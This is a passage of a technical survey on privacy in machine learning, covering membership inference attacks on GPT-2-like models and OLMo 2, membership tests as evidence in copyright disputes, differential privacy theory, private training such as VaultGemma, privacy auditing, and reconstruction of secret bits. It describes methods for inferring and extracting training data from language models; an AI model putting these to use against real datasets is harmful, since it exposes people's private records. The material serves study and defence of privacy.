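Most membership attacks on large language models had performed little better than guessing, but few had used reference models, because training even one is expensive. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out how well LiRA could perform.

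They measured success mainly by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. They first trained each model for one pass over a *compute-optimal* amount of text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the 1-billion-parameter model reached only 0.553. When they kept the dataset fixed instead of enlarging it with the model, larger models leaked more.

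Repeating training data also increased leakage. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total amount of training. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low false-positive rates, however, extra passes did not increase the number of members detected and sometimes reduced it.

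Hayes and colleagues used LiRA because it outperformed RMIA in their tests. Tao and Shokri dispute this choice, arguing that the tests used a version of RMIA that differed from the published method. They consider the two attacks about equal when there are many reference models and RMIA better when there are few.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single document more directly. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, along with its training data and the order in which the data was used. Banaei and colleagues prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject area, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. They then repeated a late stage of the model's training, 50 billion tokens long, with the chosen documents replacing a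 small part of the text. The released model serves as a control, because it was trained on the same data in the same order except for the replacements.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one document in each pair inserted into the training data once. Training on a document raised the model's probability for each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, relative to its untrained partner. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. With the released model as the reference, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack detected only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

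If the scores of members and non-members followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.767 would give a detection rate of about 10%. The measured rate is lower partly because the attack used one cutoff for every kind of document. Non-member scientific papers from arXiv had the highest scores, which raised the cutoff for everything else. With a separate cutoff for each source, the attack detected 52% of inserted posts from the question site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

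No real attacker has such a perfect reference model. A model trained by the same recipe on the same data in a different order was almost as good when used as the reference, with an AUC of 0.745, while the public checkpoint from before this training stage gave only 0.603. Attacks without a reference model stayed below 0.57.

Evidence of training adds up across documents, as evidence of membership does across the attributes of an average. The mean difference within a pair was 0.71 of its standard deviation, and combining m pairs multiplies this ratio by √m. Thirteen pairs give a separation of 2.6 standard deviations, enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. The same test needs 87 pairs when the earlier checkpoint is the reference.

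Repeating a document in training has a similar effect. The average gain for arXiv papers grew in proportion to the number of copies, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. The last three figures are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. Later training weakens the effect. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial gain by the end, but fine-tuning the finished model to follow instructions preserved 89% of the average effect.

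### Membership as evidence in disputes

Authors, artists and news publishers have sued AI developers for training on their work, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the proposal fails on statistical grounds. A convincing test needs a low false-positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags a model that was not trained on the work. To measure this rate, an expert would have to train many copies of the model without the work and see how often the test flags them. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and training even one copy would be extremely expensive.

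One substitute is to run the test on documents written after the developer finished collecting data. But the false-positive rate over those documents can differ from the rate for the document in question across models that never saw it. Suppose that, by chance in training, half of all models have a low loss on a certain article they never saw, while every model has a high loss on all other unseen articles. A test that flags low losses would wrongly flag that article half the time, but trying it on the other articles would suggest that it never produces false positives. Newer documents also differ in topic and style. Banaei and colleagues recount that on several published benchmarks built this way, classifiers that did not use the model separated "members" from "non-members" better than the best reported attacks.

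Choosing documents from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the difference between the two groups, but this works only for material from that period. The developer may also have collected the source much earlier, in which case even the documents from just before the cutoff were never in the training data.

Another proposal compares the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probability it assigns to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the real version, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan writing about Harry Potter. Publishing a work changes the rest of the internet, so comparing it with an unpublished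 draft does not show how the model would have behaved if the work had been left out of its training data.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on some arXiv papers made others that the model never saw about 4.2% more probable per token, a larger change than the 2.3% from inserting a paper itself. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) similarly found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. An accused developer could demonstrate this in court to discredit the test.

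Zhang and colleagues propose remedies that do not require retraining. A publisher can hide a random string, called a *canary*, in the code of a web page before anyone collects it, and later rank all the possible strings by the probability the model gives them. If the developer did not train on the page, the model does not depend on which string the publisher chose, so the chance that the canary ranks in the top k of N equally likely strings is at most k/N. With 10,000 possible strings, a test that requires the canary to rank in the top ten therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, whatever the rest of the training data contained.

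Coin flips between matched documents, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, could serve the same purpose. Suppose a publisher releases one document from each of 13 pairs, chosen by coin flip, and keeps the others secret. If the developer trained on none of these documents and their release did not influence other training texts, each released document is equally likely to score above or below its partner. The chance that at least 11 of the 13 released documents score higher than their partners is then 1.1%. A good reference model makes such a result more likely when the developer did use the documents, but the false-positive rate depends only on the coin flips.

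A *watermark* spreads the random choice over a whole text. A secret random seed divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the published text favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour them too. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage with 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected, which would happen by chance with probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Canaries, coin flips and watermarks all have to be in place before publication. For works already published, Zhang and colleagues recommend showing that the model can reproduce a long, unpredictable passage word for word from a short prompt, which would almost never happen by chance. This evidence is strong but often unavailable. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for one of their models. Of these, 713 were members, but even the one easiest to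 extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing it.

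## Differential privacy as a bound on every privacy attack

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a record, whereas a membership attack measures what one particular attacker can learn. The limit holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other record in the dataset. To achieve it, the algorithm that processes the data has to make random choices, usually by adding noise.

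Two datasets are *neighbours* if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. Publishing an exact average therefore provides no differential privacy, however many people it covers, because an attacker who knows all the other records can subtract them and recover the last one. The attacks on published averages in the previous section were harder because the attacker did not know the other records.

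The term δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. A guarantee with δ = 1/n therefore does not rule out an algorithm that always discloses somebody's full record.

### The error rates left to an attacker

Suppose an attacker uses the output to decide whether the dataset included a certain record. Let E be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "present". The definition then implies that the true-positive rate, 1 − β, is at most e^ε·α + δ, where α is the false-positive rate. Applying the definition to the outputs outside E, with the two datasets swapped, gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε·β + δ.

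*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved the first of these bounds for δ = 0. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) showed that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when both inequalities hold for every test and every pair of neighbouring datasets. Differential privacy is therefore equivalent to a limit on membership inference by an attacker who knows the rest of the data.

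Adding the two inequalities gives α + β ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). If δ = 0 and the record was equally likely to be present or absent, the attacker's accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest accuracy at even odds | Highest true-positive rate at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A survey method called *randomised response* reaches these limits. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and lies otherwise. At ε = 1, anyone who assumes an answer is true is right 73% of the time.

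### Stating the whole trade-off function

The two numbers ε and δ describe the privacy of most algorithms poorly, so Dong and colleagues proposed *f-differential privacy*, which specifies a whole trade-off function f. An algorithm satisfies it if, for all neighbouring datasets and every false-positive rate α, the attacker's false-negative rate is at least f(α). The (ε, δ) definition is the special case in which f is made of straight line segments, given by the two inequalities above.

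The main example is the *Gaussian mechanism*, which adds normally distributed noise to a statistic before publishing it. Let Δ be the statistic's *sensitivity*, the most it can change when one record changes, and let the noise have standard deviation Δ/μ. On two neighbouring datasets, the outputs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are at most μ standard deviations apart. Telling the two datasets apart from the output is therefore at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1). Dong and colleagues call this guarantee *μ-Gaussian differential privacy*.

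For example, the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 0.001, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives μ = 1. The average without noise may have a standard error of up to 0.016 as an estimate of the population average, so the noise adds little to the error.

A μ-Gaussian guarantee is equivalent to an infinite collection of (ε, δ) guarantees, with

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

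With μ = 1, the mechanism satisfies the definition for ε = 1 and δ = 0.127, for ε = 2 and δ = 0.021, and for ε = 4.4 and δ = 0.00001. The trade-off function shows that an attacker at even odds can be right at most 69% of the time, whereas the last pair alone gives a limit of 98.8%.

### Processing an output and releasing several

Processing a differentially private output without going back to the data cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. Any event about the processed result is also an event about the original output, so the same inequality applies. A company can therefore publish a privately trained model and let people query it without limit or fine-tune it on other data, and the guarantee for the original training data stays the same.

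Privacy loss adds up over several releases about the same people, which researchers call *composition*. A hundred Gaussian releases with μ = 0.1 each amount to a single release with μ = 1. If we measure each output in units of its own noise, the 100 outputs form a point in 100 dimensions with standard normal noise in every direction. One record moves the centre by at most 0.1 in each dimension, so by at most √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 in total. In general, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared individual μs, even if the analyst chooses each statistic after seeing the earlier results.

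For (ε, δ) guarantees, the simplest rule is to add up the values of ε and of δ. A hundred releases with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 then have a total ε of 10. Kairouz and colleagues note that this total cannot be improved if δ has to stay at zero. If the total δ may be as large as some small δ′, an earlier theorem reduces the total for k releases to

kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k·ln(1/δ′)),

which is 5.9 here for δ′ = 0.00001. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact set of pairs that describes the worst case.

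Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for composition, which shows that the combined guarantee from many small privacy losses approaches a Gaussian one. In this example the Gaussian guarantee has μ = 1, and their simulations suggest an approximation error of only about 0.001. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore be right at most about 69% of the time, whereas ε = 5.9 alone would allow 99.7%.

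Dong and colleagues cite a proof that finding the exact smallest total ε is #P-hard when the releases have different guarantees, and therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) solves the case in which every release satisfies the same two (ε, δ) guarantees at once. Its solution also gives upper and lower approximations for other trade-off functions. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025) derives rules for algorithms that combine private steps in other ways, such as choosing between them at random.

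### Private gradient descent

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. At each step, the training program computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient lists the changes to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. The program then adjusts the parameters by the average of these gradients.

The private version first *clips* each gradient, shortening it to length C if it is longer. It then adds normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum of the clipped gradients. Including or leaving out one example changes this sum by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ. Composition extends the guarantee to the whole training run, and the guarantee also covers the finished model because it is computed from the noisy sums.

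Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained a Google language model with 1 billion parameters in this way from the start. They used σ = 0.614 and 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 text sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. If every sequence had taken part in every step, composition would give μ = 515, which is no protection. They report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

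The difference comes from choosing each batch at random. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 4 in 100,000 chance of entering a given batch. The attacker learns nothing about a sequence from a step that did not use it, and does not know which steps did.

Large batches also make the noise tolerable. An average of clipped gradients is never longer than C. The noise in VaultGemma's average gradient has a length of about 0.04C across a billion parameters, but with a batch of 1,000 sequences and the same σ, it would be about 19C. Private training is also less stable and needs much more computation, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement.

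### The exponential mechanism

Numerical noise can't be added directly to an output that is a category or a choice from a list. The *exponential mechanism*, which Wasserman and Zhou attribute to 2007 work by McSherry and Talwar, instead scores each possible output using the data and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε·score/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that changing one record can change any score. Changing a record multiplies each weight, and their sum, by a factor between e^(−ε/2) and e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives the guarantee with δ = 0.

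Suppose a hospital wants to publish the more common of two diagnoses, and scores each by its number of patients. One patient changes a count by at most 1. With ε = 1, the mechanism picks the more common one 99.3% of the time when the counts are 60 and 50, but only 62% of the time when they are 6 and 5.

### One bound for three kinds of attack

Membership is often less sensitive than the contents of a record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who want to learn those contents. In *singling out*, the attacker looks for a description that fits the target's record and no other in the dataset. In *attribute inference*, the attacker guesses one property, such as a diagnosis. In *reconstruction*, the attacker tries to reproduce the record to within a stated error.

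The attacker knows the algorithm, all the other records and how likely each possible value of the missing record is. The *baseline* is the highest success rate that the attacker can reach without seeing the output. The theorem is that, for all three attacks, an f-differentially private algorithm limits the success rate to

1 − f(baseline).

The proof turns the attack into a membership test. For a fixed target record z, the test outputs "present" whenever the attacker's guess about z is right. Its true-positive rate is the attack's success rate when the dataset contains z, and its false-positive rate is the probability that the guess is right when the dataset does not contain z. By the definition of f-differential privacy, the success rate is at most 1 − f(false-positive rate).

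This holds for each z, so we can average over all the records z might be. The function 1 − f is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average success rate is at most 1 − f(average false-positive rate). An output computed without z contains no new information about z, so the average false-positive rate is at most the baseline. Since 1 − f never decreases, replacing the average false-positive rate with the baseline cannot lower the bound, which gives the theorem.

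For a Gaussian guarantee, the bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ). With μ = 1, a baseline of 1% can rise to at most about 9%, and a baseline of 0.01% to about 0.33%. The largest possible gain at this μ is 38 percentage points, from 31% to 69%.

The bound can be looser than necessary. If half of all people have a certain trait, the bound allows an attacker to infer whether someone has it with up to 84% accuracy at μ = 1. But inferring a yes-or-no trait is a test between two possible records, so the true limit is 69%, the same as for membership inference. Kulynych and colleagues prove a tighter bound that covers such cases.

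They also used the theorem to decide how much noise to add when fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They wanted to limit the gain from reconstruction to 15 percentage points for every baseline. The new bound required about 20% less noise than an older calculation based on *Rényi differential privacy*, which bounds averages of powers of the likelihood ratio. Switching to the new bound raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70% under the same limit.

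### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish the results of the 2020 census. The state-level statistics satisfy the definition with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Based on these two values alone, the limit on an attacker's gain over guessing is more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the Rényi method lowers this limit to 73 points and that their own bound lowers it to 52. The released statistics are the same in all three cases, so the higher limits are due only to less precise analysis.

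For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the reported gain in the attacker's accuracy is less than 0.001 percentage points. This is small partly because the disease is rare. An attacker who guesses that nobody has it is already right 99.99% of the time, so even full disclosure could add at most 0.01 points. The tighter bound for yes-or-no traits does give a gain below 0.001 points.

The result is different for an attacker whose baseline really is 0.01%, such as one guessing which of 10,000 equally likely values a record contains. A Gaussian guarantee with a largest gain of 52 percentage points has a μ of about 1.4. If the census guarantee has roughly this shape, the general bound allows the success rate to rise from 0.01% to about 1%, which is a hundredfold increase even though the gain is only about one percentage point.

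Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by choosing an unrealistically low baseline. The 52-point limit avoids this problem because it holds for every baseline.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects one *privacy unit*, usually a record, and a person's data may be spread over many. For language models trained on web text, Kulynych and colleagues think it is often infeasible to define a unit that covers everything about a person. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document may fill several. Some documents appear up to seven times in its training data, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For text that appears in seven sequences, ε could be as high as 14 instead of 2, and the guarantee gives no meaningful protection to a home address that appears on a thousand web pages.

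Differential privacy also doesn't protect facts about a whole population. Suppose a differentially private study finds that workers in a certain trade often develop a lung disease. An insurer can then infer that a particular worker is at high risk, whether or not that worker took part. Preventing such inferences would mean preventing the study from finding anything. De Fondeville points out that data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR make a similar distinction, since they govern the processing of personal data that someone has collected.

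The guarantee also covers only the steps that use a private algorithm. Many developers take a model trained without privacy and fine-tune it privately on sensitive data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because it may still reveal text it memorised during the original training.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

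When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest language model with public weights that had been trained with differential privacy from the start. The table compares its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy, Gemma 3 and the largest version of GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
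| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Their privately trained model, VaultGemma, trails Gemma 3, but part of the gap may come from its use of the older Gemma 2's data and methods.

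To test for memorisation, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had produced some. This test is weaker than membership inference.

Google has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion parameters, on thousands of machines, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software used for VaultGemma. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha presented a procedure for companies that want to fine-tune Gemma models on their own confidential data.

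The mathematical guarantee holds only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. *JAX-Privacy* notes that clipping, noise and batch selection have to fit together exactly, but common training software keeps them separate. This makes mistakes easy to make and hard to find by reading the code.

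## Estimating a system's privacy leakage by attacking it

A proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit on ε, but the program may contain mistakes, and the true ε may be far below the limit. In a *privacy audit*, the auditor runs the program, attacks its outputs and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success, which gives a lower limit on the true ε. If this lower limit exceeds the proved upper limit, the proof or the program contains an error.

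### Converting error rates into ε

The auditor chooses a dataset and a test record, then trains many models with the record and many without it. For each model, an attack guesses whether the record was present. Solving the earlier bound on the true-positive rate, 1 − β ≤ e^ε·α + δ, for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α).

The same bound holds with α and β exchanged, and the auditor reports the larger value.

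The auditor can only estimate α and β from counts, so the formula needs an upper confidence limit for each. Suppose an attack on 1,000 models of each kind detects the record 300 times and raises 10 false alarms. The observed rates suggest an ε of 3.4. If each limit has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence, and at that level the audit shows only that ε is at least 2.7.

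The number of trials limits the ε an audit can prove, even if the attack is perfect. If the attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials of each kind, each error rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so the audit proves only that ε is at least about 5.6. With 10,000 trials of each kind, this bound rises to 7.9. Raising it by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many trials, so proving that ε is at least 10 takes at least 81,000 models trained with the record and as many without it.

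### Auditing in one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many test records. The auditor flips a coin for each record to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and then guesses which records were included. The auditor may decline to guess about a record when the evidence is weak.

The analysis is simplest when δ = 0. Guessing each coin is then a membership test at even prior odds, so each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), as in the previous section. This holds even if the auditor already knows how the earlier coins landed. The number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach a given threshold than the number of heads in equally many independent tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

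If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, this binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.25. If all 1,000 are right, the lower bound rises to 5.8, the highest that 1,000 guesses can give. This maximum grows with the logarithm of the number of guesses instead of the number of training runs. When δ is above zero, the audit's chance of error increases by up to 2mδ for m test records, though usually by much less.

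Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 test records to audit image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with private gradient descent. The auditor could see every intermediate model and choose the gradients of the test records. For proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audited values were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the true confidence is somewhat lower than the stated 95%.

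### Why test records interfere with each other

All the test records influence the same model, so the guesses depend on each other. The binomial bound still holds, but the dependence makes it harder to guess well. A one-run auditor does not know which other test records the model used, whereas differential privacy protects even against an attacker who knows every other record.

Suppose an algorithm publishes the exact number of test records it used, out of 1,000. No finite ε holds, just as for an exact average. But the one-run auditor can do little better than guess, because one record changes the count by only 1, while the coin flips make it vary by about 16.

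Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, call this *interference*. They show that results may also be low because an algorithm exposes only a few records, or because it leaks only on rare occasions that a single run is likely to miss. For δ = 0, they prove that a one-run audit can approach the true ε only if, as the auditor adds test records, the number of records exposed almost as much as ε allows grows without limit.

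An auditor who controls the gradients can avoid interference by giving each test record its own coordinate of the model. Keinan and colleagues found that putting several records on each coordinate can raise the audited value despite the interference. With 1,000 coordinates and a proven ε of 2, the average audited value was 0.49 with one record per coordinate and 0.62 with eight, because more records offer more chances for a confident guess. They also proposed revealing the correct answer after each guess so that the auditor can subtract the effects of records already known, and they proved that the resulting bound is still valid.

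### Using the whole trade-off function

The binomial bound loses information even without interference. Suppose an algorithm publishes each of 10,000 coin flips separately, with enough Gaussian noise for μ = 1. The best guessing strategy is right 69% of the time. If 6,915 guesses are right, the binomial bound shows only that ε is at least 0.77, while the true value at δ = 0.00001 is 4.4. Guessing only in the clearest cases raises the bound, but not to the true value.

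The same 6,915 correct guesses are much stronger evidence if the auditor compares them with what each Gaussian guarantee allows. They then rule out every μ below 0.96, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.2. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison valid for dependent guesses by proving that, under any trade-off function f, an auditor does best when each coin flip passes through its own independent test with that trade-off function. This removes the penalty that grows with the number of test records.

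They also calculated how accurate an auditor's most confident guesses can be. The most confident guess out of a million should be far more reliable than a typical one, but earlier methods treated the two alike. With both changes, one-run audits gave tight results for the Gaussian mechanism, including when the algorithm uses a random subset of the data. Xiang and colleagues note that no calculation can make up for uninformative guesses, so interference can still keep an audit's leakage estimate low.

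Converting μ into ε also requires the true trade-off function to be Gaussian. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) provides some support for this assumption in private gradient descent by proving that the scores of test records approach a normal distribution.

### Which trade-off functions can be tested

Shi, Wang and Ma (2026) proved in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* that an auditor cannot, in general, test a claimed trade-off function without assuming its shape. Even if the auditor only has to separate a claimed guarantee from a much weaker one, the worst-case rates of false alarms and missed violations add up to at least 1 for every test and every sample size, so no test does better than flipping a coin.

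The proof constructs a system with a hidden privacy violation. Without the record, the system's outputs are spread evenly over far more values than the auditor will ever sample. Including the record makes a secret subset of these values more likely. Someone who knew the subset could detect the record, but the auditor almost never sees the same value twice and so can't find the subset.

Testing becomes possible if the best attacks belong to a known family of finite VC dimension, such as "answer 'present' if the score exceeds a cutoff". The auditor tries every attack in the family and adds a margin to both error rates to allow for chance. With 1,000 outputs of each kind and a 5% false-alarm rate, the margin for cutoffs on a single score is 4.7 percentage points. The impossibility result still applies if the family has infinite VC dimension.

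If the best attack lies outside the assumed family, the auditor may miss a leak, but the false-alarm rate still stays below 5%.

### Stopping an audit early

An auditor rarely knows in advance how many runs it will take to detect a violation. With a standard test, checking after every run and stopping at the first significant result inflates the false positive rate. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, simulated this procedure at the 5% level on data with no effect. Within 200 observations, about 24% of simulations had produced a false positive, and with unlimited checking all of them eventually would.

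One sequential auditing method tracks the accumulating evidence with a statistic that behaves approximately like a Gaussian process. It stops when the statistic crosses a boundary chosen to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the intended level. The number of runs it needs to detect a violation, even a subtle one, is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum possible. On deliberately faulty mechanisms with small ε, it needed 10% to 25% as many samples as another recent sequential audit.

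### Auditing a finished model

Outsiders usually cannot control even one training run. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, audit a finished model using records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. Because coin flips did not decide which records went into training, the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. The same problem undermines membership inference as evidence in court.

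They estimate each record's *propensity score*, the probability that it is a member given only its contents. Suppose this is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, an algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 0 can multiply these odds by at most e, to 10.9 to 1, so a guess of "member" may be right 92% of the time. An auditor who assumed even odds would infer an ε of 2.4 from this accuracy. They propose two corrections. One adjusts for each record's score, and the other treats the difference between members and non-members as a separate leak and subtracts it from the total.

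The corrections require independent records, accurate propensity scores and enough overlap between the groups. Cebere and colleagues obtained nonzero lower bounds for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a small version of GPT-2, using computer-generated images and text as the non-members.

### Why private gradient descent looks safer under attack

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, showed how far an audited ε can fall while the proved ε stays the same. They gave private gradient descent a filter that repeatedly discards the training examples with the largest gradients in each class. Unusual records, including most test records, tend to have large gradients. The filter removed 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10.

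The original privacy proof still applies, provided each record's score depends only on that record and the privately trained model. If two datasets differ in one record, they still differ in at most one after the k highest-scoring records are removed from each. For example, removing the highest score from {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} leaves {1} and {1, 2}.

The table shows audits of small image classifiers with a proved ε of 10. Each audit used 200 models trained with the test record and 200 trained without it.

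| Test record | Images | Audited ε without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the network | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image altered to fool the network | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

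Even the unfiltered values are not strict lower bounds. With 200 models of each kind, confidence limits alone can't prove an ε above 4.0. Modi and colleagues followed earlier audits in assuming a Gaussian trade-off function, an assumption they show can fail when batches are random or when the attacker sees only the final model. They also followed earlier audits in choosing the best cutoff on the same models they used to evaluate it. This overstates the attack's success because the best of many cutoffs does well partly by chance. When they evaluated the cutoff on fresh models instead, the audited values for ordinary private gradient descent often fell by a factor of 3 to 10.

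The filter also disadvantages minority groups. In a test with coloured digits, it removed every image from groups that made up 0.5% of their class.

### Weak attacks or loose proofs

The true ε is a maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all possible attacks, and an audit tries only a few of each. An audit can therefore prove leakage, up to the stated chance of error, but it cannot rule out further leakage, because a better attack might find it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) audited normalised variants of private gradient descent on tiny synthetic datasets and found more leakage than the standard analysis allows. Its auditing method did not scale to larger datasets, and the paper warns against treating the failure to find a violation there as evidence that the standard guarantee holds.

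Some of the gap clearly comes from weak attacks. In the table, the audited value for the same private training method on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.47 to 2.93 depending on which test record is used. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tries to make test images stronger by adjusting their pixels according to how the changes affect the audit.

Modi and colleagues also attacked their own filter. They inserted 500 test records and 600 opposing ones whose gradients cancelled out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second, raising the audited ε from 4.4 to 27.3. This shows that the filter can make leakage worse, though it does not contradict the proved value of 10, which covers a single record. The attack requires direct control of the gradients, and they failed to reproduce it using only images.

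The proved privacy bounds are nearly tight for an attacker who controls gradients and sees every intermediate model. Modi and colleagues report that audits by several groups came within about 30% of the proved ε, though these audits used the same statistical shortcuts. Real attackers usually see only the finished model. Theorists have found cases in which hiding the intermediate models greatly improves privacy, which suggests that the standard proofs can be loose for such attackers. But according to Xiang and colleagues, Cebere and co-authors had earlier constructed test records for which hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection. For ordinary images and an attacker who sees only the final model, it is still unknown whether the audited values are low because little information leaks or because nobody has yet found the attacks that would expose it.

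## Why accurate outputs must reveal training data

An audit measures how much one system leaks, but any system whose outputs are accurate enough must leak some information about its data. Theorems give the accuracy at which privacy becomes impossible for published statistics. Other theorems show that certain learning problems force a trained model to memorise examples, and researchers have measured how much language models can memorise.

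### Reconstructing secrets from approximate counts

Suppose each of n people has a secret bit, such as 1 if they have a certain illness and 0 if they don't. A system answers questions of the form "how many people in this group have bit 1?", and every answer is within E of the truth. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most 4E of the bits.

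The attacker looks for any list of n bits whose counts are all within E of the system's answers. The true list qualifies, so at least one exists. Let A be the group of people who have bit 1 but get a 0 in the attacker's list. The true count for A is the size of A, and the count from the attacker's list is zero. Both counts are within E of the system's answer, so A has at most 2E members. By the same argument, the attacker's list has a 1 for at most 2E people whose bit is 0.

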